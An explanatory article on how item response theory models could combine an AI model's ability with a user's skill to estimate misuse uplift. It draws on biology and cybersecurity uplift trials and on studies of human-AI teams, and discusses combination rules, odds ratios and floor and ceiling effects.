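# Joint models of AI ability and attacker skill for estimating uplift

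## What item response models, uplift and uplift trials are

When someone attempts a task with the help of an AI model, the chance of success depends on the task, the model and the person. Developers and outside testers usually describe a model by a score, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly or its place on an index that merges many tests. People who worry about misuse need to know how likely a particular person is to complete a particular task with the model. They can't get this from the score alone, because it is the same whether the user is a first-year student or a working virologist.

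Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing that give the probability of success on a task from the task's difficulty and the ability of whoever attempts it. Uplift trials are experiments that measure what an AI adds by comparing people who work with it to people who work without it.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

IRT starts from a table in which each row is a person who took the test, each column is a question (an "item"), and each cell records whether that person got that question right. The percentage of right answers depends on both the person's ability and the difficulty of the questions, so someone who scored 60% on a hard test may well be better than someone who scored 80% on an easy one. IRT separates the two by giving every person a number for ability, θ (theta), and every item a number for difficulty, d.

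The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Rasch published it in 1960 for intelligence and attainment tests, though the same formula had already appeared elsewhere, as Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out. It reads:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap θ − d. For a person with θ = 1 and a task with d = 2, the gap is −1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 27%. The same person has a 50% chance on a task with d = 1 and about a 73% chance on a task with d = 0.

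The units become clearer on the scale of log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A 27% chance means odds of 0.37, whose logarithm is −1, which is exactly θ − d. So on this scale the whole model is a subtraction:

| θ − d (log-odds) | Odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 5% |
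| −2 | 0.14 | 12% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |

The same increase in log-odds can produce very different increases in probability. A person whose log-odds rise from 0 to 1 gains 23 percentage points, while a rise from 2 to 3 adds only about 7.

In this model, the ratio of two people's odds of success on the same task is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), which does not depend on the task's difficulty. Someone who is one unit more able therefore has about 2.7 times the odds on every task. This matters for uplift because, if access to an AI worked like a fixed amount of extra ability, it too would multiply the odds by the same factor on every task. Whether it does is an empirical question, and there is good reason for doubt, since an AI may be excellent at one task and useless at the next.

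The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to set one person's ability or one task's difficulty to a fixed value.

A second parameter, discrimination (a), sets how sharply a task separates more able people from less able ones: P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − d))). Raising a from 1 to 2 would lower the chance that the person in the example succeeds at the harder task from 27% to 12%, and would raise the chance for someone with θ = 3 from 73% to 88%.

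### From people to AI models

Psychometricians built these tools for people sitting tests. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GRE and GMAT, two American admission exams for graduate study, have long used IRT to choose each question based on the candidate's previous answers. But the rows of the table don't have to be people. If the rows are AI models and the columns are benchmark questions, the same fitting procedure gives one ability per model and one difficulty per question.

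AI researchers now do this routinely, although Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the estimates can be unreliable when few models are compared. In a well-known example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) treated whole benchmarks as the items. Their equation has the two-parameter form above, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, but it predicts a percentage score instead of a pass or fail. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

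The research group Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says that a value on the index means nothing in isolation. Values are useful for comparing models and for estimating the score a model at that level should get on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI also publishes a separate index for cybersecurity.

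Giving each model a single ability score is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to see whether the simplest approach would give sensible results. It mostly did, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines "ability" narrowly, as performance within one benchmark domain under one testing protocol, not as general intelligence. For estimating how much a model adds to a person's chances at a laboratory or hacking task, a general index is a rough stand-in for the model's performance on that task.

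### Uplift and the trials that measure it

Uplift is the change in a person's performance that access to AI causes, compared with the same resources without it. If a novice with a chatbot does well at a task that a novice with a search engine would also have managed, the chatbot has added little. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) let novices do better than they would with the internet alone. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use a similar baseline of public tools for their work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

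*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects contradictory definitions of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, count any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute meant what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" suggests improvement, although a treatment's effect can be zero or negative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept poorly defined and therefore hard to measure. Defining uplift as a change in either direction at least covers cases where an AI misleads its user and worsens their performance.

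To measure uplift, researchers run a randomized trial. They recruit a group of people, randomly assign each person access to either the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and give everyone the same tasks. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI probably differ in skill or persistence from people who don't, so simply comparing users with non-users would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the AI. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except access to AI.

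Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using LLMs, then randomly assigned 76 people to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the web. The researchers blocked LLMs on the internet group's laptops and network. Assessors who did not know participants' groups judged whether each task had succeeded.

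Such a trial measures the effect of access to the chatbot, which can differ from the effect of using it. Participants given access still count in the AI group if they ignore the chatbot or ask it poor questions. The effect of access is arguably the right quantity for forecasting misuse, because a developer decides who gets access but has much less control over how well they use it.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, lists two ways it can get in: search engines now put AI-written answers into their results, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after the session. Either may help the internet group and so make the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. Zhang and colleagues had participants switch to a plain list of web results to avoid Google's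 AI summaries. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted that they occasionally used AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

Some uplift studies depart from the two-group pattern. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants alternate between working with and without AI from task to task, so each person served as their own comparison. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without AI on the first day and revise it with AI on the second, which let them estimate separately how much a model helps people start from nothing and how much it helps them improve what they already have.

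### Three ways to state one result

A trial with a pass-or-fail outcome produces two success rates. In the cell culture task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, about 55% of the internet group (42 of 76) and about 69% of the AI group (53 of 77) succeeded, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. There are three common ways to turn the two rates into a single figure.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
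|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 69% minus 55% | about 14 points |
| Risk ratio | 69% divided by 55% | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | odds of 53:24 divided by odds of 42:34 | 1.79 |

("Risk" is the medical word for the probability of an event, and statisticians use it even when the event is a success.)

The second and third figures are both correct and come from the same 153 people, but one looks like a modest effect and the other like a large one. Cochrane, an organisation that sets methods for reviewing medical trials, warns that readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio and so overestimate the effect, especially when the event happens to more than about 20% of people. Here, a reader who took 1.79 to mean that AI made success 79% more likely would overstate the true increase of 25% by a factor of about three. The two measures nearly agree when success is rare. For example,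 a rise from 1% to 2% is a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02.

The odds ratio is harder to picture, but it relates directly to IRT because its logarithm is a difference in log-odds, the unit the Rasch model uses for ability and difficulty. The natural logarithm of 1.79 is 0.58. If everyone in a group were equally able, access to AI would be equivalent to adding 0.58 units of ability on this task, or to making the task 0.58 units easier. This is only approximate for real groups, because their members differ in ability.

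### Where the two kinds of evidence fail to meet

Benchmarks test many models without a human user, so they can rank models finely but show little about what happens when a beginner asks the questions. Zhang and colleagues note that a test of single answers could underestimate or overestimate how much a model helps. A user who spends hours with several models can question and refine their answers, which a single answer does not capture. But a novice may also fail to draw out what the model knows or to apply it in the lab, as Hong and colleagues point out.

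Uplift trials include users, but usually only one sort of user. In the laboratory trial, 84% of participants scored 10 or below on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Gupta and colleagues deliberately restricted the biology portion of their study to people who had taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not completed a major or minor in the field. Studying non-experts makes sense because AI companies' safety policies tend to focus on them. But a trial with such a narrow range of experience provides little evidence about whether the same model would help a trained biologist more or less.

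Zhang and colleagues came closer to covering the range. On four of their benchmarks, they had scores for novices with and without AI, for AI models alone, and for experts without AI. They had none for experts with AI, so one can't tell how much the experts would have gained from it.

The trials also don't vary the model in a controlled way. Participants in both biology studies could move freely among several models, so each result reflects those models together, as one group of people chose to use them. The trials provide no rule for updating the estimate when a stronger model comes out.

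A joint response model would connect the two kinds of evidence by keeping the IRT equation but letting the chance of success depend on the person and the AI model together. A new model's benchmark results could then inform a forecast for a given kind of user. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) fits a model of this type to data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two LLMs. Nobody has yet published such a fit for biological or cyber harm.

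## How AI ability and user skill can combine in one model

Suppose a novice has a 12% chance of completing a task alone, an expert has a 50% chance, and an AI model alone has a 60% chance. These three numbers don't determine how often the novice will succeed with the AI's help. If the novice can pass the task to the AI and hand in the result, their chance is also 60%. If the task also takes hands-on skill, their chance may be much lower. Extending the IRT equation to a person working with an AI therefore requires choosing a rule for combining the AI's ability with the person's skill.

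Five simple rules cover much of the range. The table applies them to the same two users, with numbers invented for illustration. Since the IRT scale has no natural zero, one can set both the expert's solo skill θ and the task's difficulty d to 0, which puts the novice at θ = −2.

| Rule | Success with AI | Novice, alone → with AI | Expert, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | log-odds = θ − d + b, with b = 2 | 0.12 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
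| Interaction, c = −0.5 | log-odds = θ − d + b + cθ, with b = 2 | 0.12 → 0.73 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
| Interaction, c = +0.5 | same formula | 0.12 → 0.27 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
| Either suffices | p = 1 − (1 − p_human)(1 − p_AI), with p_AI = 0.6 | 0.12 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| Handoff | p = p_AI | 0.12 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.60 |
| Both needed | p = p_plan × p_execute | 0.09 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.72 |

The last row starts from different solo chances because it splits the task into planning and execution and gives each user a separate chance of success at each stage.

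### Help that acts like extra ability

The additive rule assumes that access to the AI adds the same amount, b, to every user's log-odds of success, and that the user's own skill matters as much as before. It suits work where the user still does the whole job and the AI acts as a tutor or reference book, such as working through written problems with a chatbot that explains terms and checks steps. If b = 2, everyone's odds of success rise by a factor of 7.4. The novice's log-odds go from −2 to 0, a 50% chance of success, and the expert's go from 0 to 2, an 88% chance.

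In a fuller version, b would depend on model ability η (eta) and the user's collaborative skill κ (kappa). Model ability is how well the AI does the task alone, and collaborative skill is how well the person does such tasks with an AI.

Researchers have to estimate b from people who actually worked with an AI, because b isn't simply the AI's own log-odds of success. It would be in what Wright (1995) calls a Team in *Teams, Packs and Chains*, a short note on the Rasch model. The members of a Team must agree before they act, and the group's log-odds are the sum of the members' log-odds. An AI with a 60% chance of success has log-odds of 0.41, so in a Team it would lift the novice only from 12% to 17% and the expert from 50% to 60%. An AI with a 40% chance would pull the expert down to 40%. A real user can ignore a weak AI, or use it only for the parts it does well.

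The interaction rule adds a term cθ, so that the AI's benefit depends on the user's skill. With the AI, each unit of solo skill counts as 1 + c units. A negative c suits tasks where the AI mostly supplies textbook knowledge that an expert already has. A positive c suits tasks where a user needs some background to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer. The novice reaches 73% with c = −0.5 but only 27% with c = +0.5. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with an AI roughly halved the effect of solo ability on performance on their questions, which corresponds to c of about −0.5. At c = −1, the user's skill drops out of the equation, and both users reach 88%.

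Psychometricians have built more detailed models for pairs of people. Halpin and Bergner (2018), in *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations*, fitted one to pairs working together on a twelfth-grade mathematics test. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) replaces the single ability θ with a composite of one person's trait, the partner's trait and a component unique to that pair. If the pair were a user and an AI model, the pair-specific component would represent the unusually good or bad results that user gets from that particular model. Estimating this component takes a lot of data because each pair needs its own value.

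### When one success is enough, and when the user drops out

"Either suffices" treats the user and the AI as two separate attempts, so the pair fails only if both fail. The probability of this is 0.88 × 0.4 = 0.35 with the novice and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 with the expert. The rule suits puzzles with a built-in check, such as capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text and can confirm at once that the string is right.

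Psychologists have long used a similar idea to explain why groups do better than individuals. In an experiment from the 1930s, Shaw found that groups solved problems better and suggested that interaction among members was the reason. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined Shaw's data and showed that models based solely on ability could explain them. In Wright's version, the Pack, the group succeeds as soon as one member does. But the Pack formula leaves out the case where both would have succeeded, so it gives the expert 71%, compared with 80% under "either suffices".

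The rule rests on two assumptions. The first is that the failures are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to fail on the tasks that defeat the user than on any others. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a formula that relaxes this. If e_H and e_AI are the two failure rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures, then

P(both fail) = e_H × e_AI + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_AI(1 − e_AI))

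With ρ = 0.3, the expert's chance with AI falls from 80% to 73%. The novice's falls from 65% to 60%, which is what the AI achieves alone. A correlation of 0.3 is about the highest possible for this novice, because at that point the AI can do every task the novice can. For a weak user, then, even a moderate correlation in failures makes "either suffices" give the same result as handoff.

The second assumption is that the pair recognises a correct answer when it has one. This holds in a capture-the-flag exercise, where capturing the flag confirms that the answer is correct. But when the user and the AI disagree about whether a review is fake, the disagreement doesn't show who is right, so the pair can easily keep the wrong answer.

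In a handoff, the AI does the whole task and the user passes on the result, so p = p_AI whatever the user's skill. This rule fits a written question that the user can paste into a chatbot. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call it Full Automation in their analysis of medical decisions, *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Both example users gain from a handoff, but someone with an 80% chance of succeeding alone would drop to 60%.

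*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons, if people can improve just by always following a more accurate AI. Someone attempting a harmful task presumably doesn't care about those reasons. They stay involved because they want the outcome and because some part of the work may need them.

### When the task needs both

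A task such as growing cells in a laboratory requires both a sound plan and competent execution. An AI can write or correct the plan, but a person has to handle the cells. The "both needed" model therefore multiplies the chance of a sound plan by the chance of carrying it out. The novice has a 30% chance of each, which gives a 9% chance of success overall. If the AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the novice's overall chance rises to 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. The expert starts with an 80% chance of each, so the same AI help raises the overall chance from 64% to 72%.

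Better planning by the AI can't help the novice much more, because the novice would carry out even a perfect plan successfully only 30% of the time. To raise the novice's success rate above 30%, the AI must also improve execution, for example by helping the user work out from a description or a photo what went wrong. If such coaching adds 1 to the log-odds of successful execution, the novice's execution rate rises from 30% to 54%, and the overall success rate from 27% to 48%. The expert's overall success rate rises from 72% to 82%. For physical tasks, a model's ability to coach the hands-on work may therefore matter more than further improvements in its planning.

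*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) splits every skill into a decision-level part (working out what to do) and an action-level part (doing it). It then analyses a "merged worker" who takes decisions from one party and actions from the other. In the paper's main application, the AI is better at the actions. When it takes them over, two people who decide equally well but differ in how well they act end up performing nearly equally. Celis and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why a customer-service AI helped weaker agents most. In a laboratory task, the AI instead takes over much of the deciding, so the gap in hands-on skill remains.

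In their model, a small gain in ability can also cause a sudden jump in the chance of success. A job succeeds if its overall error stays below a threshold, and in the basic example the overall error is an average over 20 skills. Averaging cancels much of the luck in the individual skills, so a worker nearly always succeeds if their expected error is slightly below the threshold and nearly always fails if it is slightly above. In one simulation, raising the decision-level ability parameter from 0.492 to 0.513 lifted the chance of success from 20% to 80%. In another, merging two workers who each succeeded 40% of the time, one slightly better at deciding and the other at acting, produced a worker who succeeded essentially every time.

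If harmful tasks behaved like this, a small improvement in an AI could matter far more than it would under the multiplication rule. I would be careful about applying the result to harmful tasks, because the jump depends on the assumptions.

When Celis and colleagues let a worker's errors rise and fall together, as on a tired day, it took a larger gain in ability to produce the same rise in success. Success can also increase much more gradually with ability if it depends on the worst error instead of the average.

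### Compensatory and noncompensatory models

Psychometricians faced a similar choice when they extended IRT to tests that draw on several skills at once. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) sets out the two main options. In a compensatory model, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. The formula adds the skills together, each with its own weight, before converting the total into a probability:

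P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

In a noncompensatory model, one skill can't stand in for another. The usual version gives each skill its own IRT curve and multiplies the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − d₁))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − d₂)))

The additive rule is compensatory, since enough help from the AI can offset any lack of user skill. "Either suffices" and handoff are even more compensatory, because a capable AI can succeed even when the user has no skill. "Both needed" is noncompensatory, and its result can never exceed the weaker of the two parts.

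Choosing the wrong form leads to wrong forecasts. In the "both needed" example, the AI raises the novice's log-odds by 1.32 but the expert's by only 0.37. An analyst who studied only novices, assumed the additive rule and applied b = 1.32 to experts would predict an 87% success rate for experts, when the true rate is 72%. The analyst would also expect a much stronger AI to bring novices close to certain success, although their success rate can't exceed 30%.

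The compensatory form is nonetheless the most common, partly because it is easier to fit. *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), an analysis of a widely used physics test, notes that this form gives only one difficulty per question, though a separate difficulty for each skill would be useful. The noncompensatory form provides these but needs many more parameters, and it failed to converge when fitted to the physics test. Work on noncompensatory models continues, and *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) combines one with a model of change over time. Still, a small trial that records only whether each person succeeded is unlikely to separate planning from execution.

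### When a pair beats its better member

The "either suffices" model with independent failures implies that a pair always does better than either member alone, but real pairs often don't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

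The average conceals a sharp split. When the person was the stronger member, the pair beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy on both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | "Either suffices" would give |
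|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. Even without that difference, a weaker user would be at a disadvantage. Suppose the user and the AI each produce an answer, their errors are independent, and the user picks one. If an expert is right 50% of the time and the AI 60%, both are right 30% of the time and exactly one is right 50% of the time. The pair reaches 80% if the expert always picks correctly when only one answer is right, and 55%, the average of the two, if the expert picks at random. To match the AI's 60%, the expert has to pick correctly in 60% of the cases where only one answer is right.

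In about 58% of cases, either the novice or the AI is right but not both, and in 92% of those cases it is the AI. The novice therefore has to pick the right answer in more than 92% of those cases to do better than someone who copies every AI answer. Even a fairly discerning novice will usually fall short of that.

Campagner and colleagues generalize this reasoning. A pair that keeps every answer its members agree on beats both of them only if the person is right more often than not when overruling the AI, and the AI is right more often than not when the person gives in to it. They checked this against seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision. The pairs beat their better member in three of the seven.

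Their counts also make it possible to test the two assumptions behind "either suffices" separately. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists were right 76% of the time alone and the simulated AI 80%. At least one of them was right in 95% of cases, which is the rate expected if their errors were independent. But the final decisions were right only 77% of the time, because the radiologists often didn't pick the right answer when only one of the two had it. In a study of bowel lesions with a real AI tool, at least one was right in 87% of cases, compared with the 94% expected from independent errors. The final decisions were right 80% of the time, above the endoscopists' 77% and the AI's 73% alone.

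In the four studies where the pair failed to beat its better member, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who would have done better to listen to it more often. In the knee study, the radiologists stuck to a wrong diagnosis against correct advice 238 times and abandoned a correct diagnosis for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three studies show the same imbalance. These counts don't fit very well with the explanation given by Campagner and colleagues, who describe a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

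A person and an AI have the best chance of improving on each other's results when they are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people and five neural networks sort distorted images into 16 categories, then combined their answers and confidence ratings statistically. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. A person paired with a network could do better than both two people and two networks, but only within a fairly narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Beating both of those pairs is usually harder than beating the better single member, since two classifiers tend to beat one. The people in this study also didn't have to choose between their own answer and the network's,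 which is the step people got wrong in the medical studies.

The pessimistic average from 2024 is best read as a result about earlier uses of AI. The experiments predate most research on conversation with large language models, and in most of them a person received a recommendation and made a final choice. In the small group of tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the pooled effect was positive (0.19), though not statistically distinguishable from zero. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better with such feedback, especially when the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative because no study had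 varied the feedback experimentally, but it suggests that users have a better chance to learn when to trust an AI if a task shows success or failure quickly, as running a program often does, than if the result takes days.

Some newer experiments have found human-AI pairs that clearly beat both members. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of the human-only and AI-only baselines. All three conditions also had recommendations from a conventional planning algorithm. Riedl and Weidmann found that on questions the user and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, people with above-average collaborative skill did about 7 percentage points better than "either suffices" predicts. This is possible because a conversation can produce an answer that neither would have reached alone. Guo and colleagues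 explicitly exclude such conversations from their mathematical limits, which cover only ways of combining finished answers.

### When advice makes a competent user worse

An AI can also turn a success into a failure. None of the gains in the table allows for this, but a small extension does. Let r be the share of cases in which a user who would have failed adopts correct advice, and w the share in which a user who would have succeeded adopts wrong advice. If errors are independent, then

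p_with AI = p_human + (1 − p_human) × p_AI × r − p_human × (1 − p_AI) × w

The middle term is the successes that the AI adds, and the last term is the successes lost to its bad advice. If r = 1 and w = 0, the user takes all the good advice and none of the bad, and the formula reduces to "either suffices". If both are 1, the user accepts everything, which is a handoff. If both are 0, the user ignores all the advice, and the result is the same as working alone.

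The bowel study gives an idea of realistic values. Endoscopists who were initially wrong ended up right 77% of the time when the AI was right, and those who were initially right ended up wrong 36% of the time when the AI was wrong. With those rates and an AI that is right 60% of the time, the novice would rise from 12% to 51% and the expert from 50% to 66%, but a specialist who succeeds 80% of the time alone would slip to 78%. The AI lowers the success rate of anyone who succeeds alone more than about 76% of the time, or more than 59% if the AI is right only 40% of the time. It is more likely to hurt skilled users because they have more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

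Across the seven medical studies, clinicians who received wrong advice abandoned between 9% and 36% of the diagnoses they had initially got right. The form of the help also seems to matter. Riedl and Weidmann applied their model to an older dataset in which people received fixed AI recommendations with explanations but couldn't ask questions. In that dataset, people with AI advice did worse than people working alone on every item that the AI got wrong. But in the conversational data, users improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. By the model's estimates, users still switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 9% of questions with the stronger AI, GPT-4o, and 12% with the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B. Switches from wrong to right were two to three times as common.

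People may accept wrong advice because they expect too much of the AI. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked participants to estimate how many of 12 trivia questions they and a partner had answered correctly. Those who received no feedback rated an AI partner 3.0 questions above themselves on average, and a human partner only 0.8 above, although the AI partners performed about as well as the human ones. Such expectations would raise both r and w, pushing a user towards handoff. The radiologists in the knee study were near the opposite extreme. They adopted correct advice in only 16% of the cases they had initially got wrong, so a more accurate AI added barely one percentage point to their score.

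## Why the answer to "who gains more" depends on the measure

Under the additive rule, an AI adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of success, so novices and experts benefit equally on that scale. But trials report success rates, and by that measure the same AI can seem to favour either group.

### An easy task and a hard task

Suppose a novice has θ = −1, an expert has θ = +1, and an AI adds 2 to the log-odds of both. On an easy task with d = −1, the novice's log-odds rise from 0 to 2 and the expert's from 2 to 4. On a hard task with d = 4, the novice's log-odds rise from −5 to −3 and the expert's from −3 to −1.

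| Task and user | Alone → with AI | Percentage points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, novice | 50% → 88% | +38 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Easy, expert | 88% → 98% | +10 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Hard, novice | 0.7% → 4.7% | +4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Hard, expert | 4.7% → 27% | +22 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the novice gains almost four times as much as the expert on the easy task, and the expert gains more than five times as much as the novice on the hard one. Measured by the risk ratio, the novice gains more on both tasks. Measured by the share of failures eliminated, the expert gains more even on the easy task, because the AI eliminates 85% of the expert's failures there and only 76% of the novice's.

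The percentage-point gains differ because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. An extra 2 log-odds adds the most percentage points for someone who starts at a 27% chance, raising it to 73%. The novice gains more on the easy task because they start closer to 27% than the expert does, and the expert gains more on the hard task for the same reason. At d = 1, where the larger gain switches from the novice to the expert, both gain 38 points.

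A stronger AI raises the difficulty at which the expert starts to gain more than the novice in percentage points. In this model, the two gain equally when the task's difficulty, d, equals their average ability plus half of b, the AI's contribution. On a task with d = 1.5, an AI with b = 2 raises the expert's probability of success by 44 percentage points and the novice's by 30. An AI with b = 4 raises them by 59 and 74. A trial of the first AI would suggest that it widens differences in skill, and a trial of the second that it narrows them, though each AI increases every user's log-odds of success by the same amount.

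Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that response probabilities are interesting only as evidence about some underlying quantity, so a researcher has to specify how the two relate before interpreting an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

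### Floors and ceilings

Uplift can be undetectable when a task is very hard or very easy. The AI in the example raises the novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.09% on a task with d = 8, and from 98.2% to 99.8% on one with d = −5. The odds ratio is 7.4 in both cases, but in a trial of ordinary size nearly everyone would fail the first task and pass the second, with or without AI.

Success on even the hard task in the table is rare enough that a study could miss the AI's effect. With 75 novices in each group, researchers would expect zero or one success without AI and three or four with it. If the result were 0 against 4, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, would give a p-value of 0.12. The researchers would then report no significant effect, even though the AI multiplies the odds of success by seven.

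Trials in both cybersecurity and biology show signs of floor effects, where a task is too hard for nearly everyone. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains with or without AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had no significant advantage in completing the full set of core laboratory tasks, although it did better at 16 of 17 steps. That pattern could arise because the full set was too hard for nearly everyone or because the AI helps only a little.

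Floors and ceilings also distort comparisons between users. The AI seems to help only experts when novices alone are stuck at the floor, and only novices when experts are already near the ceiling. Riedl and Weidmann found the largest gains among their least able users and attribute part of that to the most able having less room to improve. Removing the extreme tasks wouldn't fully solve the problem because, as Wagenmakers and colleagues point out, floors and ceilings are only its most visible form. The easy task in the table is an example, since a novice starts at exactly 50%, far from both the floor and the ceiling.

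### Does AI level skill or amplify it?

Some studies of ordinary work find that AI helps less skilled workers most, while others find that it helps skilled workers most. A field experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues with 5,179 customer-service agents found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among the least skilled. Among management consultants, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI improved the work of lower performers by about 43% and that of the top half by about 17%. However, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues in which experienced programmers made all of the productivity gains. Less experienced programmers hardly benefited, although they used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced programmers.

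To reconcile such findings, the position paper *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) proposes that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on routine tasks and widens it on complex ones. On routine tasks, AI brings novices up to a competent standard that experts have already reached, while on complex tasks, the paper argues, novices can't tell a good answer from a plausible error. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds a similar pattern in controlled experiments, where less-skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks and higher-skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended.

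The additive model predicts the same reversal if complex tasks are just harder, without assuming that experts are better at judging the AI's answers. An's explanation may still be right, but the reversal alone is poor evidence for it. A better test would be whether the AI adds more to experts' log-odds than to novices' on complex tasks. An acknowledges that few experiments compare routine and complex tasks within one design.

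The comparison with the additive model is loose, because many workplace studies measure speed or rated quality instead of success or failure. Their results also depend on the choice of scale. A 43% gain for the weaker consultants and a 17% gain for the stronger ones would be the same absolute improvement if the stronger group had started with scores 2.5 times as high. That seems a large gap for consultants at one firm, so the weaker group probably did gain more in absolute terms, but confirming this requires the starting scores.

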